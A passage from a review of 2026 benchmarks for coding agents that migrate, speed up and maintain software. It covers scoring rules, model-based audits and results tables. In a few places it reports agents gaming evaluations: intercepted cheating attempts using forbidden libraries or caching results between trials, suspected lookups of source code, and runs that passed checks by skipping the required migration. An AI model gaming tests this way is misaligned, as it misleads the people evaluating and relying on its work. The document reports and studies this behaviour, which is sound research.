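The main argument against strict scoring is that it discards information. None of the nine models in ProgramBench completely rebuilt any of the 200 programs, so the main score is zero for all of them. Yang and colleagues had to compare the models using partial results, such as the 3% of programs for which Claude Opus 4.7 passed at least 95% of the tests. *IDE-Bench* (2026) describes a task on which three models passed 91.7% of the tests in all five attempts and still scored zero, probably because of details such as output format.

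ExpertCrowd-SWE gives partial credit because a strict score would hardly separate four of its seven models, which completed only 1.0 to 3.8% of their runs perfectly. With partial credit, those four score between 32.2% and 40.0%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash is clearly ahead of the other three. In 14 tasks, however, a submission still scores zero if it violates a basic requirement, such as the rule against changing the project's own tests.

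Both kinds of score are useful, but for different decisions. A company that wants to put a migrated program into service without further work needs to know how often nothing is broken. But if a developer will finish the job, a submission with a blank description is far more useful than one that crashes, and giving both a zero hides that difference. An agent that had seen the failed check might also have fixed the description itself.

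Partial credit for behaviour makes sense only after a submission has passed the audit, because otherwise the unchanged program would get the highest score. T2J-Bench works roughly this way, giving zero to any submission that still depends on PyTorch and scoring the others by how closely their calculations and training results match the original's. The best ordinary agent scored 0.676, compared with 0.980 for solutions that the benchmark's developers wrote.

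### How reliable is the model that does the audit?

The audit decides whether a submission can score, so its errors matter. GPT-5.6 Sol judged 3,536 criteria three times each and gave the same answer every time on 96.3% of them, but consistent answers could still be wrong. Small disagreements add up because a submission has to meet every criterion. If one dissenting answer had been enough to reject a submission, 305 runs would have passed instead of 340.

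Two researchers who had not worked on the benchmark judged 156 of the runs without seeing the model's answers. They agreed with the model on 140, and the model was stricter in 14 of the other 16 cases. Twelve of those 14 submissions also failed some fixed checks, so the model's errors did not change their outcome. The other two were among the 15 runs in the reviewed tasks that passed every fixed check but failed the audit. By the researchers' standard, those two were real migrations.

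The model did not seem biased towards its own family either. It passed 57.1% of submissions by GPT models and 72.5% of the others, though differences in quality probably explain most of the gap.

It is harder to decide what counts as a migration. Hong and colleagues say the 30 runs that passed the checks but failed the audit preserved behaviour by skipping the migration. But in five of those runs, all rewrites of cmark, a C library for formatting text, the agents did write Rust. In one, Claude Opus 5 passed all 4,184 checks and seven of the eight audit criteria. It failed the remaining criterion because its code copied the C program's structure and manual memory management into "unsafe" Rust, for which the compiler relaxes some of its usual protections.

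The researchers agreed with the rejection in at least four of the five cases. Rejection is reasonable if the owner wants Rust for its protection against memory errors, since a literal translation provides little of that protection. But these agents did translate the whole program, and some developers would accept a literal translation as a first step. The 30 runs therefore include both programs that barely changed and complete translations that missed the purpose of the change.

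Some migrations can be checked without a model making this judgment. T2J-Bench runs each submission on a machine without PyTorch, so any hidden call to PyTorch fails. Pavuluri and colleagues build and start each application in the new framework's own environment. These methods are more reliable than a model's opinion of the code, but they can't detect a literal translation that no longer needs the old technology.

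ProgramBench used nine model judges to decide whether agents with internet access had cheated, for example by looking up a program's source code. The judges disagreed on 40 to 57% of the tasks for the three stronger agents tested, which shows how unreliable models can be on a more open question. They had to interpret a long record of actions, whereas the audit in SWE Refactor Bench covers narrow questions about finished code.

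### When the new program has to be faster

Companies often rewrite working software to make it run faster, but the new version can behave correctly without being faster. *CodeMeepo* (2026), a system in which several agents migrate a project together, therefore handles speed in a separate step. It accepts a new version only on evidence that its own agents did not write, and then tries to speed it up. On one production program, five rounds of this work improved half of the speed measurements, by 25% on average.

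*FRONTIERREFACTOR* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) makes speed a condition of success. Half of its 60 tasks require a faster program in the same language, and the other half require a rewrite in Rust or Go. Each submission must follow the rules on permitted libraries, pass every behavioural check, and then run faster than the original.

The speedup is the old running time divided by the new one, and the lowest speedup across several workloads is the one that counts. If three workloads each took 10 seconds and now take 5, 8 and 9.8, the ratios are 2.0, 1.25 and 1.02, so the speedup is 1.02. This would fail, because running the same program twice can produce differences of that size. The threshold is typically about 1.07 and rises when measurements are noisier. The speed test also rejects an unchanged program, because its speedup is about 1.

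Each of six models attempted every task three times, for 1,080 runs in total. The new program behaved correctly in 774 runs, but it was measurably faster than the original in only 329 of those. It was slower in 208, and the other 237 showed no clear difference. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had the highest success rate, 40.0%, while Claude Opus 5 reached 34.4%. Solutions by human experts met all the conditions and were 1.84 times as fast as the originals on average.

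Some programs became much slower. A rewritten C++ image parser behaved correctly but took about 30 times as long as before. In another task, GPT-6 Astra tried to speed up a program that reads YAML files. The running time on the model's own test fell from 1.54 seconds to about 15 milliseconds, but the speedup on the benchmark's workloads was only 1.146 times, just below that run's threshold of 1.157.

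Wang and colleagues compared how often agents preserved behaviour on each task with how often they achieved the speedup. The rank correlation across the 60 tasks was 0.042, which is practically no relationship. But the figure combines two kinds of task with opposite strengths:

| Task | Behaved correctly | Also measurably faster |
|---|---|---|
| Same language | 86.5% | 17.8% |
| Rewrite in Rust or Go | 57.0% | 43.1% |

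Rust and Go programs usually run faster than the Python, JavaScript and TypeScript programs they replace, so a correct rewrite often brings a speedup without further effort. When the language stays the same, the agent has to find out what makes the program slow. Combining the two kinds of task can hide a positive relationship within each. The correlation is also across tasks, not models, and the three models that preserved behaviour most often also had the three highest success rates. The clearer finding is that more than half of the correct programs were not measurably faster, and tests of behaviour alone would have missed all of these failures.

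The paper reports that no submission in the 1,080 runs broke the rules, but a separate audit lists 31 intercepted attempts to cheat, such as using a forbidden library or storing results between trials. The paper doesn't explain this discrepancy, though the attempts may come from other runs.

Wang and colleagues also gave GPT-6 Astra three rounds on 25 of the tasks. Its successes rose from four to ten when it received the measured speedup after each round, and to eight when it could try again without any measurements. Wang and colleagues conclude that such feedback resolves the problem, but most of the improvement could have come from the extra attempts.

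## SWE-CI and SlopCodeBench: many changes in a row to the same code

The benchmarks described so far grade an agent's code and then discard it, so a poor design never causes the agent any trouble. In the invoice program, pasted copies of the discount rule do no visible harm until the shop changes the rule. If an agent then misses a copy, the shop may quote one price and bill another.

*Needle in the Repo* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checks for such problems by inspecting the code's structure in 21 small C++ projects. One task is to extend a function that adds two numbers so that it accepts four types of number. Of 23 combinations of model and set-up, 17 produced a separate copy of the function for each type, although C++ allows a single version for all of them. Both solutions pass the tests, but the one with separate copies will need another copy for the next type of number. Across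 the benchmark, 64 of 483 results (13.3%) passed every test but failed the structural check.

A structural check depends on its author's idea of good design. Four copies of a one-line function, one for each type, do little harm if nobody ever needs a fifth type. A more neutral method is to change the requirements and see how well the program can be adapted to them.

### MaintainBench: one change per program

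MaintainBench was an early attempt to do this. In *MaintainCoder*, Wang, Ling and colleagues (2025) took problems from HumanEval, MBPP and three harder collections and wrote four kinds of changed requirement: a new feature, a different interface, a different data structure, and better error handling. One model writes a program for the original problem, and a second model adapts it to the changed requirement. The second model is always the same, so differences in the results should come from the first program rather than from the skill of the model adapting it.

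On one of the harder collections, the second model succeeded within five tries on 35.5% of the changes when GPT-4o-mini had written the original program, and on 59.5% when DeepSeek-V3 had. Better design may explain only part of this gap, because DeepSeek-V3 had also solved more of the original problems (66% compared with 44%), and a program that works is easier to extend.

Wang, Ling and colleagues also found that common measures of code quality can conflict. On another collection, a system of cooperating agents scored better than GPT-4o-mini alone on the maintainability index, a standard composite measure, but its code was more complex. The benchmark's main limitation is that each program changes only once, so the effects of poor decisions can't accumulate.

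### SWE-CI: from an old version to a newer one

SWE-CI, the benchmark from Chen, Xu and colleagues, has 100 tasks from 68 Python projects. Each task has a starting version and a target version of a project, with an average of 233 days and 71 commits of real development between them.

The agents do not repeat those 71 commits. They work towards the target version in up to 20 rounds of their own:

1. A script runs the target version's tests on the current code and records which ones don't pass.
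2. An agent called the Architect reads these tests and the code, and writes down between one and five of the most urgent requirements.
3. An agent called the Programmer edits the code to meet them. Neither agent may run the tests.
4. The next round starts from the code that the Programmer has left behind.

Both agents normally use the same model. To score a version c of the code, let n(c) be the number of the target's tests that it passes, c₀ the starting version and c* the target. The normalized change a(c) is

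a(c) = (n(c) − n(c₀)) / (n(c*) − n(c₀)) if n(c) ≥ n(c₀)

a(c) = (n(c) − n(c₀)) / n(c₀) otherwise

A score of 1 means that the code passes as many tests as the target, 0 means no net progress, and −1 means that it no longer passes any test. The overall score, called EvoScore, is a weighted average over N rounds:

EvoScore = Σ γ^i · a(c_i) / Σ γ^i, for i = 1 to N

With γ = 1, all rounds count equally. With a higher γ, later rounds count more, which favours agents that are still making progress at the end. Suppose that the starting version passes 80 tests and the target passes 100. Two agents reach these numbers of passed tests:

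| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | EvoScore, γ = 1 | EvoScore, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 90 | 95 | 95 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Agent B | 84 | 90 | 100 | 0.57 | 0.74 |

Agent A leads if all rounds count equally, and Agent B leads if each round counts twice as much as the one before.

Chen, Xu and colleagues tested 20 models. The Claude Opus models were clearly ahead, GLM-5 also did well, and newer models scored higher than older ones from the same company. Most models met all the requirements in fewer than half of the tasks. The ranking also depended on γ, which sets how much later rounds count. When they counted more, models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and MiniMax did relatively better, and Kimi and GLM models did relatively worse.

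Regressions were common. Chen, Xu and colleagues report a zero-regression rate, the share of tasks in which the agents never broke a test that had passed before. It was below 25% for most models, and only two Claude Opus models exceeded 50%. A Hacker News comment lists 71% for Claude Opus 4.6, 51% for Claude Opus 4.5, 37% for Kimi K2.5, 36% for GLM-5 and 23% for GPT-5.2, but these figures are best read as approximate because the source is informal.

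The zero-regression rate is strict. Chen and colleagues include temporary regressions, so a test that fails in round three and passes again in round four still counts against the model. Weaker models also tend to use more of the 20 rounds, which gives them more chances to break something.

### What EvoScore can show about design

EvoScore measures design only indirectly. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) describes it as a proxy that uses later pass rates as evidence that earlier decisions were good. But a model that is better at programming will also pass more tests in later rounds, whatever the quality of the code's design.

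The pattern over time doesn't settle the matter either. Agents made most of their progress in the first four rounds, as one would expect if bad decisions were slowing them down. Chen, Xu and colleagues' simpler explanation is that agents meet the easy requirements first.

They also compared successful solutions with the developers' own work. The agents changed fewer lines, and their code scored lower on the maintainability index. Chen, Xu and colleagues conclude that the developers added the extra lines to improve the code's structure. But some of those lines may have had nothing to do with the tests, since developers do many things over 233 days that no test requires. The maintainability index is also one of the measures that gave contradictory results in MaintainBench.

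### SlopCodeBench: agents extend their own programs

In SWE-CI, human developers chose the original design. Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) designed *SlopCodeBench* so that agents would face the consequences of their own choices. "Slop" is slang for low-quality AI output produced in large amounts. The benchmark has 36 problems, each with three to eight steps called checkpoints, for a total of 196 checkpoints.

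At the first checkpoint, the agent writes a program from scratch. At each later one, it receives a new description and its code so far, but no record of its earlier reasoning. The descriptions cover only the program's external behaviour, such as the commands it accepts and the output it prints. The agent never sees the tests or their results, and it doesn't know what the next checkpoint will require.

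One problem is to build a tool that searches source code:

1. The tool searches Python files for exact text or for regular expressions, a standard notation for text patterns. It prints one line per match with the file, the position and the matched text.
2. It also has to search JavaScript and C++ files, and a rule can apply to only some of the languages.
3. It has to find patterns in the structure of the code. In a pattern such as `print($X)`, the placeholder `$X` stands for any single piece of code that fits there. If `$X` appears twice, both places must contain the same text.
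4. It has to select code by further criteria and correct matches automatically.
5. It also has to support Go, Rust and Java.

An agent can solve the first checkpoint with a short program that finds files ending in `.py` and searches each one as plain text. If the agent has written that file ending into several functions, it must change all of them at the second checkpoint. The third checkpoint is harder because plain text search can't identify code structure, so the tool needs a parser to analyze that structure. The fifth is comparatively easy if the program handles each language through a common interface, but laborious if every function has its own branches for Python, JavaScript and C++.

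Orlanski and colleagues show a solution in which one function had grown to 117 lines by the fifth checkpoint. It contained a branch for each kind of rule and most of the program's decision logic.

### How one early mistake fails every later step

The tests are cumulative. At each checkpoint, a script runs the new tests and all the tests from earlier checkpoints, and the benchmark reports three scores:

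- The strict score counts a checkpoint only if the program passes every test, old and new.
- The isolated score ignores the tests from earlier checkpoints.
- The core score includes only tests of behaviour that the current description explicitly mentions or shows.

Suppose the search tool counts columns from 0 instead of 1 when a match is at the start of a line, and only one test from the first checkpoint covers this. The agent doesn't learn that the test failed, so the fault will probably remain. If it does, and everything the agent adds later is correct, the agent still fails all five checkpoints by the strict score, but only the first by the isolated score.

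Strict scores can therefore be low even for an agent that is usually right. If an agent has an 80% chance of getting each new step right, and never repairs an old mistake or breaks an old feature, its chance of passing the fifth checkpoint is 0.8^5, or 33%, and its average chance across all five is 54%.

The table shows some of the results, in percent. The first three rows are from Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard as of November 2026, and the others are from the original paper.

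| Model | Strict | Isolated | Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 16.3 | 31.6 | 69.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 14.3 | 32.1 | 70.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 14.3 | 29.6 | 74.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8 | 28.1 | 66.8 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 11.2 | 26.0 | 60.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 10.7 | 18.9 | 51.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7 | 20.9 | 67.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2 | 20.9 | 65.8 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 2.0 | 4.1 | 28.1 |

GPT-5.5 had the best strict score of the 15 models in the original paper, passing 29 of 196 checkpoints. These came from 18 problems, so it typically passed one or two checkpoints of a problem and failed the rest. No model passed every checkpoint of any problem. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best core score, although the paper's text names Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 57.7% in the paper's table.

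Newer models have made little progress on the strict score. GPT-6 Astra passed 32 checkpoints, only three more than GPT-5.5. More reasoning doesn't reliably help either, since Claude Opus 5.5 scored 14.3% at medium effort and 12.8% at a much higher, more expensive setting.

The isolated scores show that errors carried over from earlier checkpoints explain only part of the failures. GPT-5.5's score roughly doubles when the old tests no longer count, but the model still fails 72% of the checkpoints. Earlier errors can affect even this score, because the new tests run on the accumulated program. For example, a fault in how the search tool counts columns can make a new test for JavaScript files fail.

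The largest difference is between the isolated and core scores. GPT-5.5 handled the described behaviour at two thirds of the checkpoints, but at more than half of those it failed a test of error handling or a less obvious case. Agents have to infer many of these cases from the description. Some requirements, such as the sort order for several matches of the same pattern, appear only in an example.

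Some of these tests could be unfair, like the ones OpenAI found in the SWE-bench benchmarks. A second researcher reviewed every problem, and Orlanski and colleagues consider all of them solvable in principle. But they don't report a complete solution for each one, which would be stronger evidence that the problems are solvable.

The core pass rate fell from 64.6% at the first checkpoint of a problem to 35.5% at the last, while the cost per checkpoint more than doubled. Agents may have been struggling with their own earlier code, but the last checkpoints may also be harder in themselves. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) points out that results from a sequence can't separate the two causes.

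### Verbosity and structural erosion

Orlanski and colleagues also measured the quality of the code, using two formulas that don't depend on whether it works. The first is verbosity, the share of lines that are wasteful or duplicated:

verbosity = lines flagged by a rule or duplicated elsewhere / all lines

The paper uses 137 rules to identify wasteful code. One of the rules on Snorkel AI's page flags `a < b and b < c`, which Python programmers can shorten to `a < b < c`. A line that is both wasteful and duplicated counts once, so a 200-line program with 50 wasteful lines and 40 duplicated lines, 15 of which are both, has a verbosity of (50 + 40 − 15) / 200, or 0.375.

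Snorkel AI's leaderboard also lists the two parts of verbosity separately, and these figures don't fit the definition. GPT-5.5 scores 0.89 for wasteful lines but only 0.32 for verbosity, which is the combined share and so can't be smaller than either part. At least one column must measure something else.

The second measure, structural erosion, is meant to detect programs in which a few functions have taken over most of the logic. It builds on cyclomatic complexity, which is one plus the number of points where a function can take different paths. The original invoice function has a complexity of 4, because it contains a loop, an `if` and an `and`. Each function then gets a mass:

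mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of the total mass that belongs to functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose that a search tool has three functions:

| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_rules` | 4 | 16 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| `write_match` | 6 | 25 | 6 × 5 = 30 |
| `find_matches` | 20 | 100 | 20 × 10 = 200 |

Only `find_matches` is above the limit, so erosion is 200 / (16 + 30 + 200), or 0.81. If a developer splits it into four smaller functions, each with a complexity of 10 or less, erosion drops to 0. The split may make the program easier to read, but erosion would also drop to 0 after an arbitrary split that made it harder to follow.

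Erosion rose between the first and last checkpoint in 77% of the runs, and verbosity rose in 75.5%. The average number of complex functions per program grew from 3.6 to 23.7. In a blog post about an earlier version of the benchmark, Orlanski describes the typical problems as copied code, oversized functions and missed opportunities to share logic.

For example, the main function of a program by Claude Opus 4.7 started with 38 lines and used a standard Python library to read command-line options. By the eighth and last checkpoint, the function had 240 lines and its complexity had risen from 13 to 92. The agent had replaced the library with its own loop, which contained two nearly identical branches for each of seven options, although a single helper function could have handled all seven.

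It is less clear whether higher erosion causes problems later. Across all the runs, erosion had almost no correlation with the pass rate at the next checkpoint (−0.02) and a correlation of 0.17 with that checkpoint's cost. The number of lines in the program predicted both better, with correlations of −0.21 and 0.50. In *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both* (2026), which compares two ways of structuring an application, the erosion results also went in the opposite direction from the main structural result. Erosion is useful for describing how complexity is distributed, but it isn't an established measure of how hard a program is to maintain.

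### The comparison with 473 human projects

Most programs grow more complicated as developers add features, so the rise in erosion could be normal. To check this, Orlanski and colleagues applied the same measures to 473 open-source Python projects, from small hobby projects to major frameworks, sampling up to 30 commits from each.

| | Agents | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
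| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Share in which verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |
| Share in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

The agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose and 2.0 times as eroded as the human code. The averages for human projects hardly varied with popularity, so the contrast isn't limited to famous, carefully maintained software. Some of the recent human code was probably written with AI, but this is unlikely to matter much, because verbosity and erosion in the same projects changed only slightly after January 2024.

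The comparison has other weaknesses. Orlanski and colleagues based many of the rules for wasteful code on habits they had observed in agents, so the rules may miss wasteful habits more typical of people. An agent also builds a small tool in at most eight large steps, while many of the human projects are mature libraries in which a single commit changes very little. Orlanski and colleagues report that erosion grew five times as fast per step in the agents' code, but an agent's checkpoint and a sampled human commit are not comparable amounts of work.

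High verbosity isn't always a sign of neglect. The widely used machine-learning library Transformers scores 0.45 for verbosity, slightly above the agents' average, mainly because it has a separate implementation for each family of models.

Some newer models also do much better than the average for agents. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra has a verbosity of 0.16 at its highest listed effort setting, below the human average. Its erosion at that setting is 0.56, well above the human average, and its erosion at medium effort is 0.70.

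### Better prompts improve the start

The standard prompt for the first checkpoint tells the agent to implement a program that fully meets the description, then adds, "That is all you need to do." It doesn't ask for code that is easy to extend. Orlanski and colleagues therefore tried two other prompts on three OpenAI models. The "anti-slop" prompt lists habits to avoid, such as heavy nesting, unnecessary checks and very large functions. The "plan-first" prompt has similar style rules and tells the agent to plan before writing code.

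| Model | Prompt | Strict score | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Standard | 11.2% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Anti-slop | 11.2% | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Plan-first | 8.2% | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | Standard | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.4 | Anti-slop | 9.2% | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.4 | Plan-first | 9.7% | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5.5 | Standard | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
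| GPT-5.5 | Anti-slop | 9.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| GPT-5.5 | Plan-first | 8.2% | 0.29 | 0.25 |

Both prompts made the code cleaner from the first checkpoint on. With the anti-slop prompt, code from GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 had lower average erosion than the human projects. But quality usually declined as the agents added features, at about the same rate as without the prompts. Only GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt ended with better code than it started with.

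The prompts also raised costs by about 12% on average. Cleaner code did not lead to more correct programs. GPT-5.5 passed 11 fewer checkpoints with the anti-slop prompt than with the standard one, while GPT-5.3-Codex passed the same number with both. If erosion were a major reason for the failures at later checkpoints, halving it should have raised the strict score, unless the longer instructions distracted the models from the task.

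### Real histories or invented problems?

Orlanski and colleagues argue that a benchmark based on a project's history, such as SWE-CI, can't test whether agents design software well, because the starting version already contains the developers' design and the agent only has to follow it.

In SWE-CI, both agents can read the target version's tests, which can reveal further parts of that design. If a test calls `member_discount(10000)`, this shows that the developers moved the discount rule into its own function, and the agent can do the same without having recognised the need for it. The projects are also public, so the target version may have been in a model's training data.

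These are good reasons not to treat SWE-CI as a test of original design. But maintainers usually inherit a design, and they can normally read the existing tests. SWE-CI's set-up is unrealistic mainly because the tests describe features that nobody has built yet. In an ordinary project, a developer would get a request from a user and have to decide what to test.

The problems in SlopCodeBench avoid these hints, but they are less like real projects. According to Snorkel AI's catalogue, Orlanski wrote 33 of the 36, and four of them are about the online game EVE Online. The researchers dropped problems that didn't test design decisions or that leading agents could solve in one go. The results therefore show what happens when new requirements strain a design, but not how often that happens in ordinary work. The problems are also public now, so contamination could affect future scores.

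An unexpected requirement can also make a reasonable decision look bad. An agent asked for a Python search tool has no particular reason to prepare for Rust and Java, and many experienced developers would advise against building for needs that may never arise. Hardcoding `.py` at the first checkpoint is easier to defend than leaving it hardcoded after the second checkpoint adds two more languages.

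Researchers could combine the two approaches by taking successive releases of a real program and describing to the agent only the changes that users could see. The agent would write the first release itself and then extend its own code, without access to the developers' tests. The order and size of the changes would come from real users' needs, and the agent would still have to work with its own earlier design choices. To limit contamination, the program would have to be private or newer than the model's training data.

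## CodeThread and SWE-Maintain: is agent-written code harder to build on?

The falling scores in SlopCodeBench could mean either that agents' own earlier code holds them back or that the later checkpoints are harder. Two studies from 2026 separate these explanations by giving an agent the same later task twice, once on code that developers wrote and once on code that an agent wrote. The model, the instructions and the tests stay the same, so a consistent difference in success has to come from the starting code. Patel, Hou and colleagues published their method, CodeThread, in June in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*. Pan, Zhang and colleagues followed in October with a benchmark called SWE-Maintain, in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*

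The two papers' findings appear to conflict. Patel and colleagues conclude that agents' code is harder to maintain than people's, but Pan and colleagues found no measurable disadvantage when the agent's earlier work passed its tests.

### CodeThread: an agent rebuilds the developers' functions

CodeThread converts a task from an existing benchmark as follows:

1. A script deletes the bodies of the functions involved in the task and keeps their names and inputs. A language model describes what the missing code should do.
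2. An agent writes the missing bodies.
3. A script tests the result. The rebuilt code must pass every pass-to-pass test and still fail every fail-to-pass test, which means that it works as before but doesn't yet resolve the original issue.
4. The agent receives the original issue and tries to resolve it in the rebuilt code. In a separate run, the same model tries to resolve it in the developers' code.

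In the invoice program, the description would be based on the faulty function, which gives the discount only above 100 euros. The agent should rebuild that behaviour before it receives the complaint about an order of exactly 100 euros. If it wrote `>=` straight away, there would be nothing left to fix, and the task would be excluded.

Patel and colleagues started with 1,377 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Multilingual, SWE-Bench Pro and FeatBench, a collection of feature requests. They tested four models in the SWE-agent scaffold and compared them on the tasks that passed the filter for all four. The table shows the percentage-point change in resolve rate when the agent built on its own code instead of the developers'. The task counts and the last column are calculated from the published percentages.

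| Model | Verified (99 tasks) | Multilingual (32) | Pro (259) | FeatBench (16) | All 406 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −5.1 | −3.1 | −7.7 | +6.2 | −6.2 |
| GPT-5 | −1.0 | +3.1 | +0.8 | −12.5 | 0.0 |
| GLM 4.7 | −3.0 | −3.1 | −13.1 | −6.2 | −9.6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −6.1 | −3.1 | −6.9 | 0.0 | −6.2 |

In 12 of the 16 comparisons, models resolved more tasks when building on the developers' code than on agent-written code. The largest drop was 13.1 points, or 34 tasks, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro. The FeatBench results mean very little, since Claude's gain of 6.2 points is one task and GPT-5's loss of 12.5 points is two. Over all 406 tasks and four models, the resolve rate was 51.2% on the developers' code and 45.8% on agent-written code, a drop of about 5.5 points. The drop doesn't apply to every model, since GPT-5 resolved 187 tasks from either starting point.

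Averaged over the models, the drop was largest for refactoring, at 8.2 points. It was 6.8 points for tasks that combine refactoring with a new feature, 6.3 for new features and 4.1 for bug fixes. The order is uncertain because there were only 70 refactoring tasks and the results on them varied widely between models. GLM 4.7 lost 15.7 points, while GPT-5 gained 2.9.

### What the static measures missed

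To look for causes, Patel and colleagues analysed 405 cases in which an agent succeeded from one starting point and failed from the other. In about 65% of them, the agent succeeded only from the developers' code. They then checked which differences between the two versions of the code predicted which one the agent would succeed from.

Two of the measures count the paths through a function or penalize nested conditions, and two others measure length. These closely resemble the erosion and verbosity scores in SlopCodeBench. When applied to the rebuilt code, none of the four helped predict which version would lead to success.

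A better predictor was whether the agent had changed how the code checks its inputs or handles errors. A language model identified these changes, and a person who reviewed 50 of its labels agreed with 48 on this point. When the agent had made such a change, the odds that the human version was the successful one were 1.83 times as high (95% interval 1.15 to 2.92).

The odds also rose when the agent added more lines in the second step than it had added to the developers' code. But that measurement comes from the second attempt, so the extra lines may be a result of the agent's difficulties rather than their cause.

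One example is a C function that moves data between the machines of a cluster. When the move fails, the developers' version returns zero, which tells the calling code to stop. The agent's version checks the error message for certain words and, if it finds them, prints the error and continues. The existing tests didn't cover this case, but a test for the follow-up task did. In a TypeScript program, an agent added an extra `disabled` property that stopped a click from opening a dialog box, and all nine tests for the follow-up task failed.

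Both examples show an undetected regression, which a developer would normally call a bug rather than poor maintainability. Neither shows code that is hard to understand.

This kind of change explains only part of the gap. A model judge examined 262 cases in which only the run on the developers' code succeeded and the agent's rebuilt code differed in more than style. The difference was unchanged after the second step in 85.9% of them, but the judge linked it to the failed test in only 54 cases, or 20.6%. It classified the failure as unrelated in most of the others. Even combined, all the factors in the statistical analysis predict the direction only weakly.

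### SWE-Maintain: three real changes in a row

Pan and colleagues wanted to distinguish two problems that an agent can leave behind. One is technical debt, in their narrower sense of "code debt", where the code works but is harder to change. The other is an inherited test failure, where the code is already wrong when the next task begins. A developer would deal with the first by refactoring and the second by fixing a bug.

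SWE-Maintain has 100 episodes from 50 Python projects. Each episode has three real changes by developers, in their original order, such as a bug fix followed by two new features. An agent receives a short instruction for each change and never sees the tests. It makes the second and third changes twice, once starting from the developers' code for the earlier changes and once from its own. Before accepting an episode, Pan and colleagues applied the developers' patches in order and checked that all the earlier tests kept passing, apart from a few that a later change deliberately made obsolete.

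They tested five systems, including OpenHands and Claude Code, each with GPT-5.6 Luna and with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. This gave 1,996 pairs of runs on the second and third changes.

At the first change, both runs start from the same code, so any difference between them is chance. The runs labelled as agent history scored 1.8 points higher, with a 95% interval from 0.0 to 3.7. At the later changes, agents solved the new task 5.6 points less often when they started from their own code (interval 4.1 to 7.2). The loss appeared in all ten combinations of system and model, and grew from 4.0 points at the second change to 7.2 at the third.

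The success rate fell from 33.6% to 19.6% when the tests from earlier changes also had to pass. Each combination completed all three changes without a failure in at most 24% of episodes.

### Most of the loss comes from tests that already failed

Pan and colleagues then split the later changes by the state of the agent's own code at the start. In the next table, "all tests" means the code passes the tests for the new task and for every earlier one. The last two columns give the difference in percentage points between working from the agent's code and from the developers' code.

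| State of the agent's code | Pairs | All tests, developers' code | All tests, agent's code | Difference, all tests | Difference, new task only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −14.0 | −5.6 |
| Some earlier tests fail | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −21.9 | −7.6 |
| All earlier tests pass | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | +2.3 | −1.4 |
| All earlier tests pass, new task not yet solved | 619 | 54.3% | 57.0% | +2.7 | −1.1 |

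In 68% of the pairs, the agent's code already failed earlier tests. These pairs account for more than 90% of the loss on the new task. The last row excludes cases where the earlier code had already solved the new task or where Pan and colleagues couldn't check whether it had. In that row, the agents did 2.7 points better on their own code, but the 95% interval runs from −0.5 to +6.1, so the advantage could be due to chance.

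Part of the 21.9-point loss in the second row comes from how the benchmark scores success. An old fault left in place counted against the agents, even though nobody had told them their code was failing and the new instruction didn't ask them to repair it. The 7.6-point loss on the new task alone is better evidence of real harm.

An example comes from unidiff, a library that reads descriptions of changes to files. The first task was to add a function that accepts such a description as a string. Claude Code with DeepSeek-V4-Flash split the string into lines but lost the line endings, so its code failed the hidden tests. The second task was to make a related part of the library accept strings too. The agent read its earlier function, copied the same method and failed again. When it started from the developers' code instead of its own, it solved the second task.

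Faulty code doesn't cause every inherited failure. In 28% of the cases with failing tests, the agent had produced no valid change, so the next task started from a program missing a feature or fix. Another 26% involved a missing name or a function with different inputs, and some of these could reflect the developers' choice of names more than a real fault. But when the code ran and only gave wrong results, agents still solved the new task 4.4 percentage points less often.

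Pan and colleagues say the last row of the table rules out a disadvantage larger than half a point, which is true of the "all tests" measure. But for the new task alone, the difference is −1.1 points and its interval extends to −3.8, so a small disadvantage remains possible. The two differences can have opposite signs because agents broke earlier behaviour less often when they had written the earlier code themselves.

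They also looked for features of the agent's code that made the next task harder, such as its length, its complexity and the number of other components that depend on it. They found none, but this is weak evidence because only 36 tasks were solved on the developers' code but not on the agent's. The agents were more likely to succeed on their own code and fail on the developers' code when their earlier change had touched the functions that the next task needed.

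### Why the two studies disagree

Failing tests can't explain the drops in CodeThread, because the filter removed every version that failed a pass-to-pass test. The fair comparison is therefore between CodeThread's average loss of about 5.5 points and the last row of SWE-Maintain's table. The intervals for that row exclude a loss of 5.5 points on either measure, so the two results really do differ. The set-ups differ in several ways:

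| | CodeThread | SWE-Maintain |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GLM 4.7, MiniMax M2.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
| Scaffolds | SWE-agent | Five systems |
| What the agent did earlier | Rebuilt 3.5 functions on average | Made one or two changes to a working program |
| Size of a developer's patch for the later task | 3.3 files and 6.3 functions on average | One file and 17 lines at the median |
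| Runs per task and starting point | One | One |

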